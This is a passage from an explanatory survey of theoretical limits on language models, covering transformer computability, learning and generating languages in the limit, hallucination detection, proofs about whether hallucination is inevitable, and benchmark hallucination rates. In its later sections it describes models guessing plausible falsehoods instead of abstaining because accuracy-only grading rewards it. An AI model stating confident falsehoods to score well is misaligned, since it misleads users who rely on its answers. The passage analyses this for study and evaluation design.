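On short expressions, the agent sometimes only matched the single model or did worse, because every extra call is another chance to make a mistake, and one wrong result in the memory corrupts everything that follows.

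The experiment shows that splitting a calculation into steps can help, but it does not test the theorem. Thirty operators are far too few to cause the overflow in the proof, and the theorem would still hold if the agent had lost. The comparison was also uneven, because the single model could write at most 1,024 tokens, whereas the agent could write up to 512 per call, or more than 30,000 in total for an expression with 30 operators. Few of the single model's answers were cut off, so its limit was rarely the direct cause of failure, but the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the memory from the benefit of the larger token limit.

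### Every physical computer is finite

Defenders of the idealised proofs can reply that no physical computer is strictly Turing-complete either. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits, so it is a finite-state machine with at most 2 to the power of 137 billion states. People still call it universal because that describes its design better. The same processor could run the same programs with more memory, and knowing the number of states is almost no help in working out what the laptop can do in practice.

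Akhlaghpour applies this reasoning to precision. If a transformer needs more digits, one can run it with a more precise number format, just as one can move a program to a computer with more memory. The strict reply is that a Turing machine has unlimited tape by definition, while every real device has finite memory.

Both sides agree that real machines are finite, so a more useful test is what has to change besides memory when the task grows. A laptop needs only more memory. Li and Wang's transformers come close, because they need a longer window and a new position encoding that follows from a formula. The transformers of Pérez and colleagues need a longer window and more digits of precision.

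Cui and colleagues idealise too. Their queues and external memories can be as long as the task requires, although every real disk is finite. But they allow growth only outside the model, which fits how companies deploy language models, since adding storage is easier than changing the model. This doesn't make the proofs about growing windows wrong, and Cui and colleagues value them as statements about resources.

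### Summaries that grow and summaries that do not

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, prove that a transformer that repeatedly summarises its work can simulate any Turing machine up to a chosen memory limit. Cui and colleagues prove that a fixed model that summarises has only constant memory. These results appear to conflict but are consistent, because Brösamle and Eckstein choose a new transformer for each limit. Each transformer has a window long enough for a summary of the whole tape, and its memory is constant because the limit is fixed.

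Brösamle and Eckstein use soft attention and rounded numbers, as real models do, but the depth and width of their transformers grow with the logarithm of the limit. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. The binary logarithm of 10³⁸ is only about 126, so, ignoring constant factors, a single transformer from this family could be of moderate size and still handle any run that anyone could carry out. It would still not be Turing-complete by Cui and colleagues' definition.

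Proofs such as Merrill and Sabharwal's, in which precision grows with length, suggest that more precise numbers would help a model with long contexts, while Brösamle and Eckstein's proof suggests that a larger model would. To compare these predictions, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Models that summarised their work solved very hard puzzles reliably, while models of the same size that kept the full text failed beyond a certain length. Making the full-text models larger clearly improved their results on long contexts, but changing from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers had almost no effect. The evidence comes from one task and small models, and Brösamle and Eckstein warn that even their more realistic theory overestimates what transformers learn, for example on regular languages.

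## Learning a language from examples: identifying it and generating from it

The limits on transformers concern what a system can compute, but a learner can also fail because it has too little information. In 1967 Mark Gold proved that even a learner with unlimited computing power cannot, in general, work out which language it is seeing from correct examples alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's set-up but asked the learner to produce new correct strings instead of identifying the language. They proved that this is always possible if the candidate languages can be arranged in a numbered list. Gold's limit applies again if the learner must be able to produce *every* correct string, or must judge whether a language model ever produces incorrect ones.

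### Gold's game

An adversary and a learner both know a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one language, K, and shows the learner its strings one at a time. It can choose any order and repeat strings, but it must eventually show every string in K. After each string, the learner guesses which language on the list is K. Nobody tells the learner whether its guess is right, and it never sees a string labelled as *not* belonging to K. The learner *identifies K in the limit* if all its guesses are right from some point on. It doesn't have to know when it has reached that point.

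Suppose the list contains only two languages, one with all strings over some alphabet and the other with just the strings of even length. The learner can guess "even length" until it sees a string of odd length, and then switch to "all strings". This succeeds in the limit, because if K contains all strings, the adversary must eventually show an odd one. But no fixed number of examples is enough, because the adversary can make all of them even in length, and K could still be either language. So this pair meets Gold's standard but not the stricter one of being right after a number of examples set in advance.

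Gold was motivated by a claim from psycholinguistics that infants learn grammar from correct sentences alone. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) calls this claim contentious, since some researchers argue that parents also give children negative examples.

### Why identification can fail

Kleinberg and Mullainathan explain Gold's result with integers in place of strings. Their list contains every endless arithmetic progression, but the proof needs only a few of them: the set of all integers, and the sets "−1 and upwards", "−2 and upwards" and so on. The adversary plays as follows:

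1. It shows 0, then −1, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If it continued like this for ever, K would be "−1 and upwards", so a successful learner must guess that set at some point.
2. As soon as the learner does so, the adversary shows −2 and then continues upwards from where it stopped. Now the learner must at some point guess "−2 and upwards".
3. When the learner makes that guess, the adversary shows −3, and so on.

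If there is one of these guesses that the learner never makes, the adversary stays at that stage forever, and the learner fails to identify K. If the learner makes all of them, the adversary eventually shows every integer, so K is the set of all integers and the learner has been wrong infinitely often. Every learner therefore fails on at least one language, though not necessarily the same one.

The proof doesn't limit the learner's computing power, so even an oracle for the halting problem would not help. Dana Angluin showed in 1988 that drawing the examples independently at random from K does not make an unidentifiable collection identifiable either (described in Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, *On the Limits of Language Generation*, 2024).

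In 1980 Angluin found the exact condition for identification. Every language L on the list must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of strings from L such that no language on the list lying strictly inside L contains the whole set. Once the learner has seen L's tell-tale, it can guess L without risking that K is one of these smaller languages. The set of all integers has no tell-tale, because a finite set whose lowest number is −40, for example, also lies inside "−40 and upwards". *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) adds that the tell-tales must also be accessible to the learner.

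Every finite list of languages meets Angluin's condition, but the regular languages do not. The language of all strings has no tell-tale, because adding all even-length strings to any finite set of strings gives a regular language that contains the set but does not contain every string.

Linguists have often taken such results as support for the view that children need some inborn knowledge of language, which would shorten the list of candidate grammars (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026). But Gold's theorem supports this view only if children must settle on exactly the right grammar from correct sentences alone, presented in any order, however unhelpful.

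Richer examples can also remove the limit. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) describes work in which the learner receives a record of how a machine recognised each string. This makes languages identifiable throughout the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks formal languages from the regular languages upwards.

### Asking for new strings instead of a name

In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's version of the game, the learner answers each example with a string. It *generates from K in the limit* if, from some point on, every string it outputs belongs to K and has not yet appeared among the examples. Every language in the collection must be infinite, or the learner would run out of new strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm can generate in the limit for every *countable* collection, meaning one whose languages can be put in a numbered list.

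With the two languages above, the task is trivial. Any unseen string of even length belongs to both, so the learner can generate correctly from the start without identifying K. Arithmetic progressions are almost as easy. After seeing 3 and 7, the learner can generate 11, 15, 19 and so on, because the step between neighbouring numbers in K must divide 4. This works even if the learner doesn't know whether K has a first number or what that number is.

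Sometimes the learner cannot be certain that any particular unseen string is valid. Suppose each language consists of an infinite, increasing arithmetic progression and a finite set of arbitrary stray numbers. All the examples so far might be strays, so every unseen number is missing from some candidate language that fits the examples. The learner can still succeed by taking the two largest examples and adding their difference to the larger one. Eventually the adversary will have shown all the strays, and the two largest examples will both come from the progression. Every output from then on is valid, although the learner never knows when it has reached this point.

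A simple general strategy is to go through the list in order and keep each language until an example contradicts it. This can fail if a larger language that contains K comes before K. For example, if K is "strings of even length" and "all strings" comes before it, no example will ever contradict "all strings", and the learner may output strings of odd length forever.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids this trap. A language is *consistent* if it contains all the examples so far. It is *critical* if it is consistent and lies inside every consistent language that comes before it on the list. At step *t*, the learner looks at the first *t* languages, finds the last critical one and outputs an unseen string from it. Two facts explain why this works:

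- K eventually becomes critical and stays critical. Only finitely many languages come before it. If one of them does not contain all of K, the adversary must eventually show a string that it lacks, and it is then no longer consistent. The earlier languages that remain all contain K.
- Each critical language lies inside the critical languages before it. Once K is critical and among the first *t* languages, the last critical language is therefore either K or a part of K, so all its strings are valid.

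Suppose the first three languages on the list are all strings, the strings of even length, and the strings whose length is divisible by four, and K is the second. At step 1 the learner considers only the first language, so it may wrongly output a string of odd length. If the first three examples have lengths 4, 8 and 12, all three languages are critical at step 3, and the learner outputs a string whose length is divisible by four, which is valid. When an example of length 6 appears, the third language drops out and the learner returns to the second. All its outputs since step 2 have been valid, even though it changed languages and never determined which one was K.

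A program may be unable to check whether one infinite language lies inside another. The final version of the algorithm therefore compares longer and longer finite portions of the languages, which only requires checking whether a given string belongs to a given language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also extended the theorem to prompts, where the learner has to complete the given beginning of a string, provided that every language on the list contains arbitrarily long completions of it.

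Gold's theorem does not carry over to generation. A learner that can name K can also generate from it, so generation is no harder than identification. Carrying the limit over would require a reduction in the other direction, a method that turns any generator into an identifier. No such method can exist, since generation is possible for some collections where identification is not.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan conclude that generating language does not fundamentally require any statistical regularities in the examples. But their theorem does not show that language models learn this way, or that these models will stop making mistakes. It assumes that the true language is on the learner's list and that the learner can check whether any string belongs to any language on the list, and it sets no limit on how long the learner may take to succeed.

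### Producing every valid string

The algorithm can keep its outputs valid by staying within a small part of K. Suppose K is the set of all integers and the lowest example so far is −40. The number −41 is valid, but a cautious learner won't output it because the examples so far would also fit a language that starts at −40. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to *mode collapse*, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. They left open whether a learner could avoid both invalid outputs and mode collapse.

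In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for most collections of interest, a generator cannot achieve *breadth*, which means that the set of strings it might output eventually becomes exactly the set of all unseen strings in K. In the example with integers, the generator's possible outputs would have to include −41 if K is the set of all integers and exclude it if K starts at −40. One could therefore identify K from those possible outputs.

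A generator with breadth can be turned into an identifier, unlike an ordinary generator. At step *t*, we combine the examples so far with everything the generator might output, and name the first language on the list that agrees with this combined set on the first *t* possible strings. From some point on, the combined set is exactly K. Every language that comes before K and differs from it does so on some string, so the comparison rules it out once *t* is large enough. Gold's limit therefore also applies to generation with breadth.

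The reduction works only if there is a way to tell whether the generator could output a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that there is one for any generator that writes one token at a time, including a language model that can use a code interpreter. In *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) then removed this requirement by adapting the adversary's strategy from Gold's proof to generators, and found that breadth is possible exactly when the collection is identifiable. Their proof uses only the fact that a generator cannot have exact breadth for two different languages at once. It therefore also covers other goals that a generator cannot meet for two languages at once, such as having a strictly lower rate of invalid outputs for K than for any other language on the list.

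Allowing the generator to miss finitely many strings makes generation possible for some collections that cannot be identified. Take the set of all positive integers and every set that lacks just one of them. The set of all positive integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers is also contained in a set that lacks some other number. But a generator can succeed if its possible outputs are all the unseen numbers except the smallest. If K lacks 7, then 7 is the smallest unseen number once 1 to 6 have appeared, and every possible output is valid from then on. If K lacks nothing, the generator misses only one unseen number at any time. However, no generator can meet even this easier standard for the regular languages.

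An algorithm can meet a still weaker standard for every countable collection. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes an algorithm by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei whose outputs over the whole game cover at least half of K. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the learner is not allowed to repeat examples and the adversary can show the other half first.

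Kalavasis and colleagues summarise their first paper by saying that a language model with breadth must hallucinate, which here means that it must be able to output strings outside K. That is correct under their definition, which counts a string as a possible output even if its probability is tiny. A standard language model gives every token some probability, so unless its software excludes the least likely tokens, it can in principle output every string, valid or not. The theorem doesn't limit how often invalid strings appear. There are separate proofs that every language model must make errors, but they use other definitions.

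### Detecting invalid outputs

Gold's limit also applies to checking a model's outputs. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which K is the set of all correct statements. A detector sees examples from K and can check whether the model outputs any particular string. It must eventually settle on the right verdict about whether the model outputs anything outside K. Karbasi and colleagues proved that such a detector exists exactly when the collection is identifiable.

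We can turn an identifier into a detector by checking the first *t* possible strings against the identifier's current guess at the language. The detector reports a hallucination if the model outputs any of these strings that is not in the guessed language. Its verdict is correct once the guess is correct and *t* is large enough.

Conversely, a detector could be used to build an identifier, so detection is impossible wherever identification is. At step *t*, the identifier runs the detector on each of the first *t* languages that still fits the examples, treating that language as a model's set of outputs. If a language lacks part of K, the examples eventually rule it out. If it contains all of K and more, no example can rule it out, but the detector eventually reports that it includes strings outside K. K passes both tests, so by choosing the first language that passes, the identifier eventually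 settles on K.

Suppose, for example, that a model can output every integer. It is free of errors if K is the set of all integers, but not if K contains only the integers from −40 up. A detector given no examples below −40 cannot distinguish these two cases.

Labelled errors remove this obstacle. Suppose the adversary lists every possible string and labels each one as in K or not. The detector reports a hallucination if the model outputs any string that has been labelled as wrong, and otherwise reports none. If the model makes errors, at least one of its wrong strings must eventually appear with its label, and the detector's verdict is correct from then on. This works for every countable collection, and the detector doesn't use the list of candidate languages. Kalavasis and colleagues found in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that labelled errors also make generation with breadth possible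 for every countable collection.

Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training with human feedback, in which people tell a model when its answers are wrong. The support is limited because the theorem assumes that someone eventually labels every possible string correctly. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels are enough and what happens if some are wrong.

The impossibility also depends on asking for one verdict on everything the model might output. For a single statement, a detector can answer "wrong" until the statement appears among the examples and "right" from then on. Its verdict is correct in the limit, even without labelled errors, because every correct statement eventually appears. This method is useless in practice because it amounts to waiting for the answer. An impossibility theorem about single statements would need a stricter standard than success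 in the limit, such as a deadline.

### Limits on generation itself

A stricter version of generation requires the learner to propose a whole language from the list at each step, instead of a single string. From some point on, every proposed language must lie inside K. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) gives a list of three languages on which no learner can do this if it remembers only its previous proposal. *GenLimitLib* (2026), a formal library of results in this field, shows that deterministic learners with unlimited memory also fail on these three languages if an adversary may mix the learner's own earlier outputs into the examples. This result applies the same example to two restrictions that seem unrelated, and it improves on an earlier example that needed four languages.

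Kleinberg and Mullainathan's main theorem on ordinary generation doesn't give the number of examples the learner needs, but they proved that some fixed number is always enough for a finite collection of languages. For example, if two languages share exactly 1,000 strings, the adversary can show all 1,000, and no other string is then certain to be valid. The next new example shows which language is K, so 1,001 examples are enough. In general, the number is one more than the size of the largest *finite* overlap among any of the languages. The learner needs no examples for the pair "all strings" and "strings of even length" because their overlap is infinite.

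Arenas and colleagues proved that this number can be impossible to compute. They considered context-free languages, whose grammars can describe nested structures such as balanced brackets. No algorithm can output a sufficient number of examples for every pair of grammars that generate infinite context-free languages.

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Arenas and colleagues convert any program into two grammars whose shared strings are complete records of the program's run. Each grammar checks only some of the steps, but together they check them all. Every step in the record ends with one of two separators, so a program that halts after *t* steps gives exactly 2ᵗ shared strings. If an algorithm reported that a million examples were enough, there would be fewer than a million shared strings. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the program would have to halt within 19 steps if it halted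 at all, so running it for 19 steps would settle whether it ever halts.

For every pair of grammars, some number of examples is still enough, and the learner can still succeed in the limit. But there is no general method for finding out in advance when its outputs will become reliable.

For regular languages, the number is computable but can be enormous. A simple case of Arenas and colleagues' construction uses strings of 0s and 1s and restricts only the odd positions. The first language allows at most ten 0s in those positions. The second allows at most ten 1s there without a 0 in between. Both are infinite, and a small machine that counts to ten can recognise each. A string in both languages can have ten 0s in the odd positions, with ten 1s in each of the eleven gaps before, between and after them, making 120 symbols in those positions. The even positions can contain anything, so the two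 languages share more than 2¹²⁰ strings, or about 10³⁶. With four languages of this kind, the number is more than 2 to the power of 10,000. In the worst case it grows double-exponentially with the number of languages, meaning the exponent grows exponentially.

How tasks rank in difficulty also depends on the standard. Pattern languages, such as the set of all strings made by writing a word twice, form one of the few natural infinite families that are identifiable in the limit. Yet Arenas and colleagues found pairs of pattern languages for which the number of examples needed for generation grows exponentially with pattern length.

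These numbers measure when the learner's last possible error occurs, which can be long after the learner has become useful. Consider a learner that outputs an unseen string belonging to every language still consistent with the examples, whenever one exists. With the two regular languages above, it can be right for more than 10³⁶ different examples in a row, until the adversary has shown every shared string. It may then make one mistake, and the next new example shows which language is K. With *k* languages, this learner makes at most *k* − 1 mistakes if the examples never repeat, because the next new example after each mistake rules out at least one language. For context-free languages, however, a program cannot always follow this strategy, because deciding whether two grammars share another string can be as hard as the halting problem.

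Arenas and colleagues themselves suggest that generation may be easier in practice if the languages that models encounter have only small finite overlaps.

### Allowing errors at a fixed rate

Generation in the limit allows only finitely many errors, but real language models keep making them. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore allow errors to continue forever, as long as the long-run share of steps with an error does not exceed a chosen rate. This change matters only for uncountable collections, which are too large to fit in a numbered list, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm already works for every countable collection.

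One such collection uses an endless tree in which every point branches to two others. The first point holds one string, each point on the second level holds two, each on the third holds three, and so on. Each endless path down the tree defines a language made up of all the strings along it. When the adversary shows a string from some point, the learner knows that the other strings there are valid too. But when the adversary shows the last string at a point, the learner has to guess which branch comes next, and the adversary can take the other one, so the learner makes infinitely many errors. Since each level holds more strings than the last, these errors become rarer, and the error rate tends to zero. After a million different examples, the adversary can have completed at most 1,413 points, so the error rate is at most about 0.14 percent.

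A learner cannot generate from this collection with only finitely many errors, but it can with a long-run error rate of zero. Panigrahi and colleagues also proved that for every error rate above zero, up to 100 percent, there is a collection that a learner can generate from at that rate but not at any lower one. For the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers, that rate is 100 percent. If the adversary always shows a number larger than any that either player has named so far, the learner never outputs a valid new number.

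Languages that a finite grammar or program can describe form a countable collection, because one can list all finite descriptions. For these languages, letting a learner keep making errors can still improve its *coverage*, the share of K that it eventually outputs. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) considers an adversary that permanently withholds part of K. If the adversary shows a steady 10 percent of K, the best known guarantee for a learner that eventually stops making errors is 5 percent coverage. A learner that keeps risking errors can cover at least 90 percent, and the share of its outputs that are wrong still tends to zero.

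Strauss and colleagues also relax the rule that every output must be new. If the adversary shows all of K and the learner may repeat known strings in some fixed share of its outputs, however small, the learner's coverage can reach 100 percent. It can use that share to copy the examples, so every string in K eventually appears among its outputs.

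## Whether language models must hallucinate

People usually say a language model *hallucinates* when it states something plausible but false, such as a made-up birthday or court case. Some researchers have proved that language models must hallucinate, and others have proved that the probability of hallucination can be as small as one likes. The results are compatible because the researchers define hallucination differently and make different assumptions about the model, its training data and the questions people ask.

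### A truth chosen to contradict the models

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) replaces facts about the world with a *ground truth function* f, which gives exactly one correct output for every possible input. A model trains on pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and its answers may change after each pair. It hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of training, its output differs from f's on at least one input. A model would meet this definition even if, at every stage, it had only one wrong answer among a trillion right ones.

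The proof is a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose a program can list all the models in question. Each model gets a row in a table, each question gets a column, and the cells contain the models' answers. Here is a small version with answers that are numbers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
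| Model A | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model B | 4 | **2** | 5 |
| Model C | 9 | 7 | **5** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Each correct answer is one more than the bold number above it, so Model A is wrong on question 1, B on question 2 and C on question 3. The full table has infinitely many rows and columns, with a separate row for each stage of a model's training. More training only moves the model to another row, which also contains a mistake.

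A small change makes every model wrong infinitely often. Let the correct answer to question *k* be one more than the largest answer to that question in the first *k* rows, which gives 5, 8 and 6 in the example. Then A is wrong on every question, B from the second question onwards, and C from the third.

The argument covers any single model and any list of models that a program can produce. One such list contains all models that run in polynomial time, as every existing language model does. A better architecture, more training data or a different prompt makes no difference, and neither does combining several models, because the combination is itself a model.

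However, the proof takes the models as given and then constructs a truth on which they fail. It shows that every model would be wrong in some possible world, but not that any particular model is wrong in ours. Xu and colleagues infer that, because their formal world is part of the real one, real models must hallucinate too. The diagonal argument alone does not support this, since nobody chose the actual facts to contradict a model.

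One of the paper's own examples shows where the errors come from. A model learns how some items rank, as in a list of films, and then has to predict which of two new items comes first. The training examples don't settle this, so the model can only guess, and the proof uses whichever ranking makes the guess wrong. If a coin toss decided the ranking instead, the model would be right half the time.

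Xu and colleagues also name tasks whose correct answers do not depend on the model. One is deciding whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another. No program can do this for every pair of statements, so a model that always answers yes or no must sometimes be wrong. This limit is real, but it applies to every computer program. Web Directions similarly notes that even a pocket calculator hallucinates under the proof's definition, because there are functions it cannot compute.

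Another task is to list every string of *n* letters that contains only a's and b's. Sikka and Sikka also use this example in their forward-pass argument. There are 2ⁿ strings, so no model that runs in polynomial time can finish the list for every *n*. Xu and colleagues tested the task on two versions of GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and both succeeded with six letters and failed with seven. The list for seven letters has only 128 strings, which fit easily into the models' context windows, so the theorem does not explain why they failed.

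### Outside knowledge and other exceptions

Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that learn about f only from pairs of inputs and outputs. They write that the theorem is "inapplicable" to models that use outside knowledge, such as search engines and databases, because these models receive further information about f. They say guardrails, which are rules that people program to control a model's behaviour, could help in the same way. They consider it an open problem how well either method works on a large scale.

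The exception is correct for sources whose contents depend on the truth. The diagonal argument requires the model's answer to be fixed before the correct answer is chosen. If the model looks up the correct answer, changing that answer also changes the model's, so the argument no longer works.

But Xu and colleagues also mention calculators and code interpreters, which contain no information about an arbitrary f. A model with a calculator is another program, with its own row in the table. A fixed database helps only with the questions it covers.

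The impossibility also disappears if a program can list all the possible truths. Xu and colleagues prove that some model can then learn any of them perfectly from finitely many examples. It can use the first function on the list that fits the examples so far. If f is tenth on the list, nine well-chosen examples are enough to rule out the nine functions before it. The learner in Gold's game cannot always rule out earlier candidates, because it never sees a string labelled as incorrect.

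Their treatment of refusals is less clear. Under the formal definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination unless it is f's output. Yet in discussing practical implications, they say that a model that never answers never hallucinates. A model may refuse any number of questions, but once it answers one that its training data didn't cover, some possible truth makes the answer wrong.

### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

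In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it. They define an error in almost the same way, but allow a question to have several acceptable answers. They prove that there is a single truth on which *every* language model is wrong infinitely often. No program can compute this truth, because such a program would itself be a model that is always right.

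They then judge models by a different standard, the probability of an error on a randomly chosen question. Infinitely many questions can have a very small total probability. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on all the others makes errors on infinitely many questions. But the probability that a randomly chosen question is one of them is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. If the model learns the next ten answers, the probability falls to about one in a billion, though the model is still wrong on infinitely many questions.

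Something similar is true however people choose their questions, because some finite set of questions always accounts for 99 percent of the probability, a larger finite set for 99.9 percent, and so on. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, for any truth and any distribution of questions, enough training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes. The proof assumes that the training questions are drawn independently from the same distribution as the questions people will ask, and that all the training answers are acceptable. The training sample may still be unrepresentative, but more data can make the chance of this as small as one likes.

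The proof uses a program that stores every training question with its answer, repeats the answer if the question comes up again, and otherwise outputs nothing. With enough data, the program will have stored almost every question anyone is likely to ask.

Suppose questions contain only 26 letters and spaces, and 99 percent of them have at most 20 characters. To be 97 percent sure that the probability of hallucination is below 3 percent, Suzuki and colleagues' formula requires about 10³⁴ training examples. The number grows exponentially with the length of the questions. A better training method would not remove this growth, because they also prove that with too little data, every method has a worst case in which it is wrong at least half the time on average.

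To fix the number of examples in advance, a developer also needs to know something about how long the questions are, for example that at least 99 percent have no more than 20 characters. Without that, no number chosen in advance is enough for every distribution. Adding examples will still lower the probability eventually, but the developer cannot know how many it will take.

These requirements don't weaken the reply to Xu and colleagues, who claim that hallucination is inevitable however much data a model has. A single method that brings the error rate close to zero, however impractical, shows that the diagonal argument does not set a minimum error rate. Suzuki and colleagues add that the requirements are so large because their analysis assumes nothing about language. Real language has patterns, which should allow models to learn from far less data.

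The theorem's requirements limit how reassuring it is. A program that has memorised nearly every likely question is a poor guide to how a real model will handle a new one. The result about too little data is itself an impossibility result, and it applies to realistic amounts of data unless one assumes something about language. A low average error rate may also offer little reassurance if an attacker chooses the questions or a single mistake could be disastrous. Suzuki and colleagues accept that whether very rare errors matter can depend on the application.

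### Facts that appear only once

Neither of these results gives an error rate for a typical language model. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derive one for *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They assume that the training text contains no false statements, and they consider only arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

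Their theorem is about *calibrated* models, a term they define differently from Panigrahy and Sharan. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the probabilities with which it produces pieces of information match how often those pieces occur in real text. Training a model to predict text well tends to make it calibrated in this sense.

Suppose that 20 percent of the facts in the training data appear exactly once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing then implies that about 20 percent of the facts in further text would be new. A calibrated model therefore has to assign about 20 percent of its probability to statements that are not in its training data. It has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so almost all of this probability goes to false statements. About one in five statements the model generates about facts of this kind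 will be hallucinations.

The theorem also needs assumptions about how evenly truth and probability are spread over the unseen statements. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without one of these assumptions, the error term in the bound grows with the amount of training data, so the bound eventually guarantees nothing.

No such bound applies to facts that appear many times or to facts that follow from rules, such as sums. Most published articles are mentioned in several places, so this theorem does not explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, including the limited capacity of models. Despite their title, they say their result does not make hallucination inevitable, because later training can reduce it by making the model less calibrated.

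### Models that can say "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know", which never counts as an error. The proof is a reduction that turns any language model into a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability and invalid otherwise. If this classifier often makes mistakes, the model must also generate errors, at a rate at least about twice the classifier's, minus corrections for poor calibration and for the number of valid answers.

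"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example that if 20 percent of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a model should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthdays after pretraining. But for a calibrated model, with 364 wrong dates for each person, the exact bound is about 19 percent with a billion training examples and less than 8 percent with a million.

An uncalibrated model can avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that uses a database and a calculator to answer a fixed set of questions and do simple sums, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates by their definition, but under the formal definition used by Xu and colleagues, it hallucinates whenever it declines a question that has an answer.

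Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for *base models*, which have had pretraining but no later training. Calibration in this sense means matching the frequencies of real text. A model that no longer matches them could still accurately estimate how likely its own answers are to be right, and it needs those estimates to abstain at the right times.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still hallucinate after further training because of the way most tests are graded. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model that is 10 percent sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined are graded this way.

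"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it should be to answer, and penalising mistakes accordingly. With a threshold of 75 percent, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining scores zero. A model that is 60 percent sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. At 80 percent, it would average 0.2 points and should answer.

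*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four models gave fewer wrong answers as a result, but also fewer correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. The experiment shows that the common practice of grading by accuracy penalises caution, but it doesn't measure how much of current models' hallucination is due to that practice.

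### What "must" and "hallucinate" mean in each result

In the theorems about language generation in the limit, a model hallucinates if it could output even one invalid string. In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) instead defines hallucination as what happens when combining the contributions of a model's parts makes it more confident than those contributions justify. Karpowicz proves that this happens under certain conditions, but an answer that counts as a hallucination in this sense can still be true.

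| Result | What counts as hallucination | When it must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Differing from the truth on at least one input at every stage of training | For every model, under some possible truth |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Giving an unacceptable answer to a randomly chosen question | With enough suitable data, its probability can be as small as one likes |
| Kalai and Vempala | Stating a false arbitrary fact | At about the rate of facts seen once, if the model is calibrated |
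| Kalai and colleagues | Stating a plausible falsehood instead of abstaining | In calibrated base models; later, grading encourages it but does not make it necessary |
| Karpowicz | Being more confident than the model's parts justify | Under stated conditions on how the parts disagree and how their contributions are counted |

### How often leading models hallucinate

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge on which models may decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In late 2026, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4 percent, so they gave wrong answers to at most about 4 percent of all questions.

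Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79 percent, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model was wrong on about 12 percent of the questions. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Claude Fable 5.2 did not get 21 percent of the questions right, so its hallucination rate was about 57 percent. Excluding partial answers and refusals, about 87 percent of its answers were correct.

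A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, had the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate and a net score of zero.

Results on this test have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. In a later version of the results, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57 percent, and a net score of 20. This means it gave wrong answers to about 37 percent of all questions, or about 86 percent of the questions it did not get right. The current version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, so easier questions do not explain the improvement.

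Companies also publish hallucination rates for their own models, and these can depend heavily on how they are calculated. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its reported hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2 to 2 percent on the day it announced the model.

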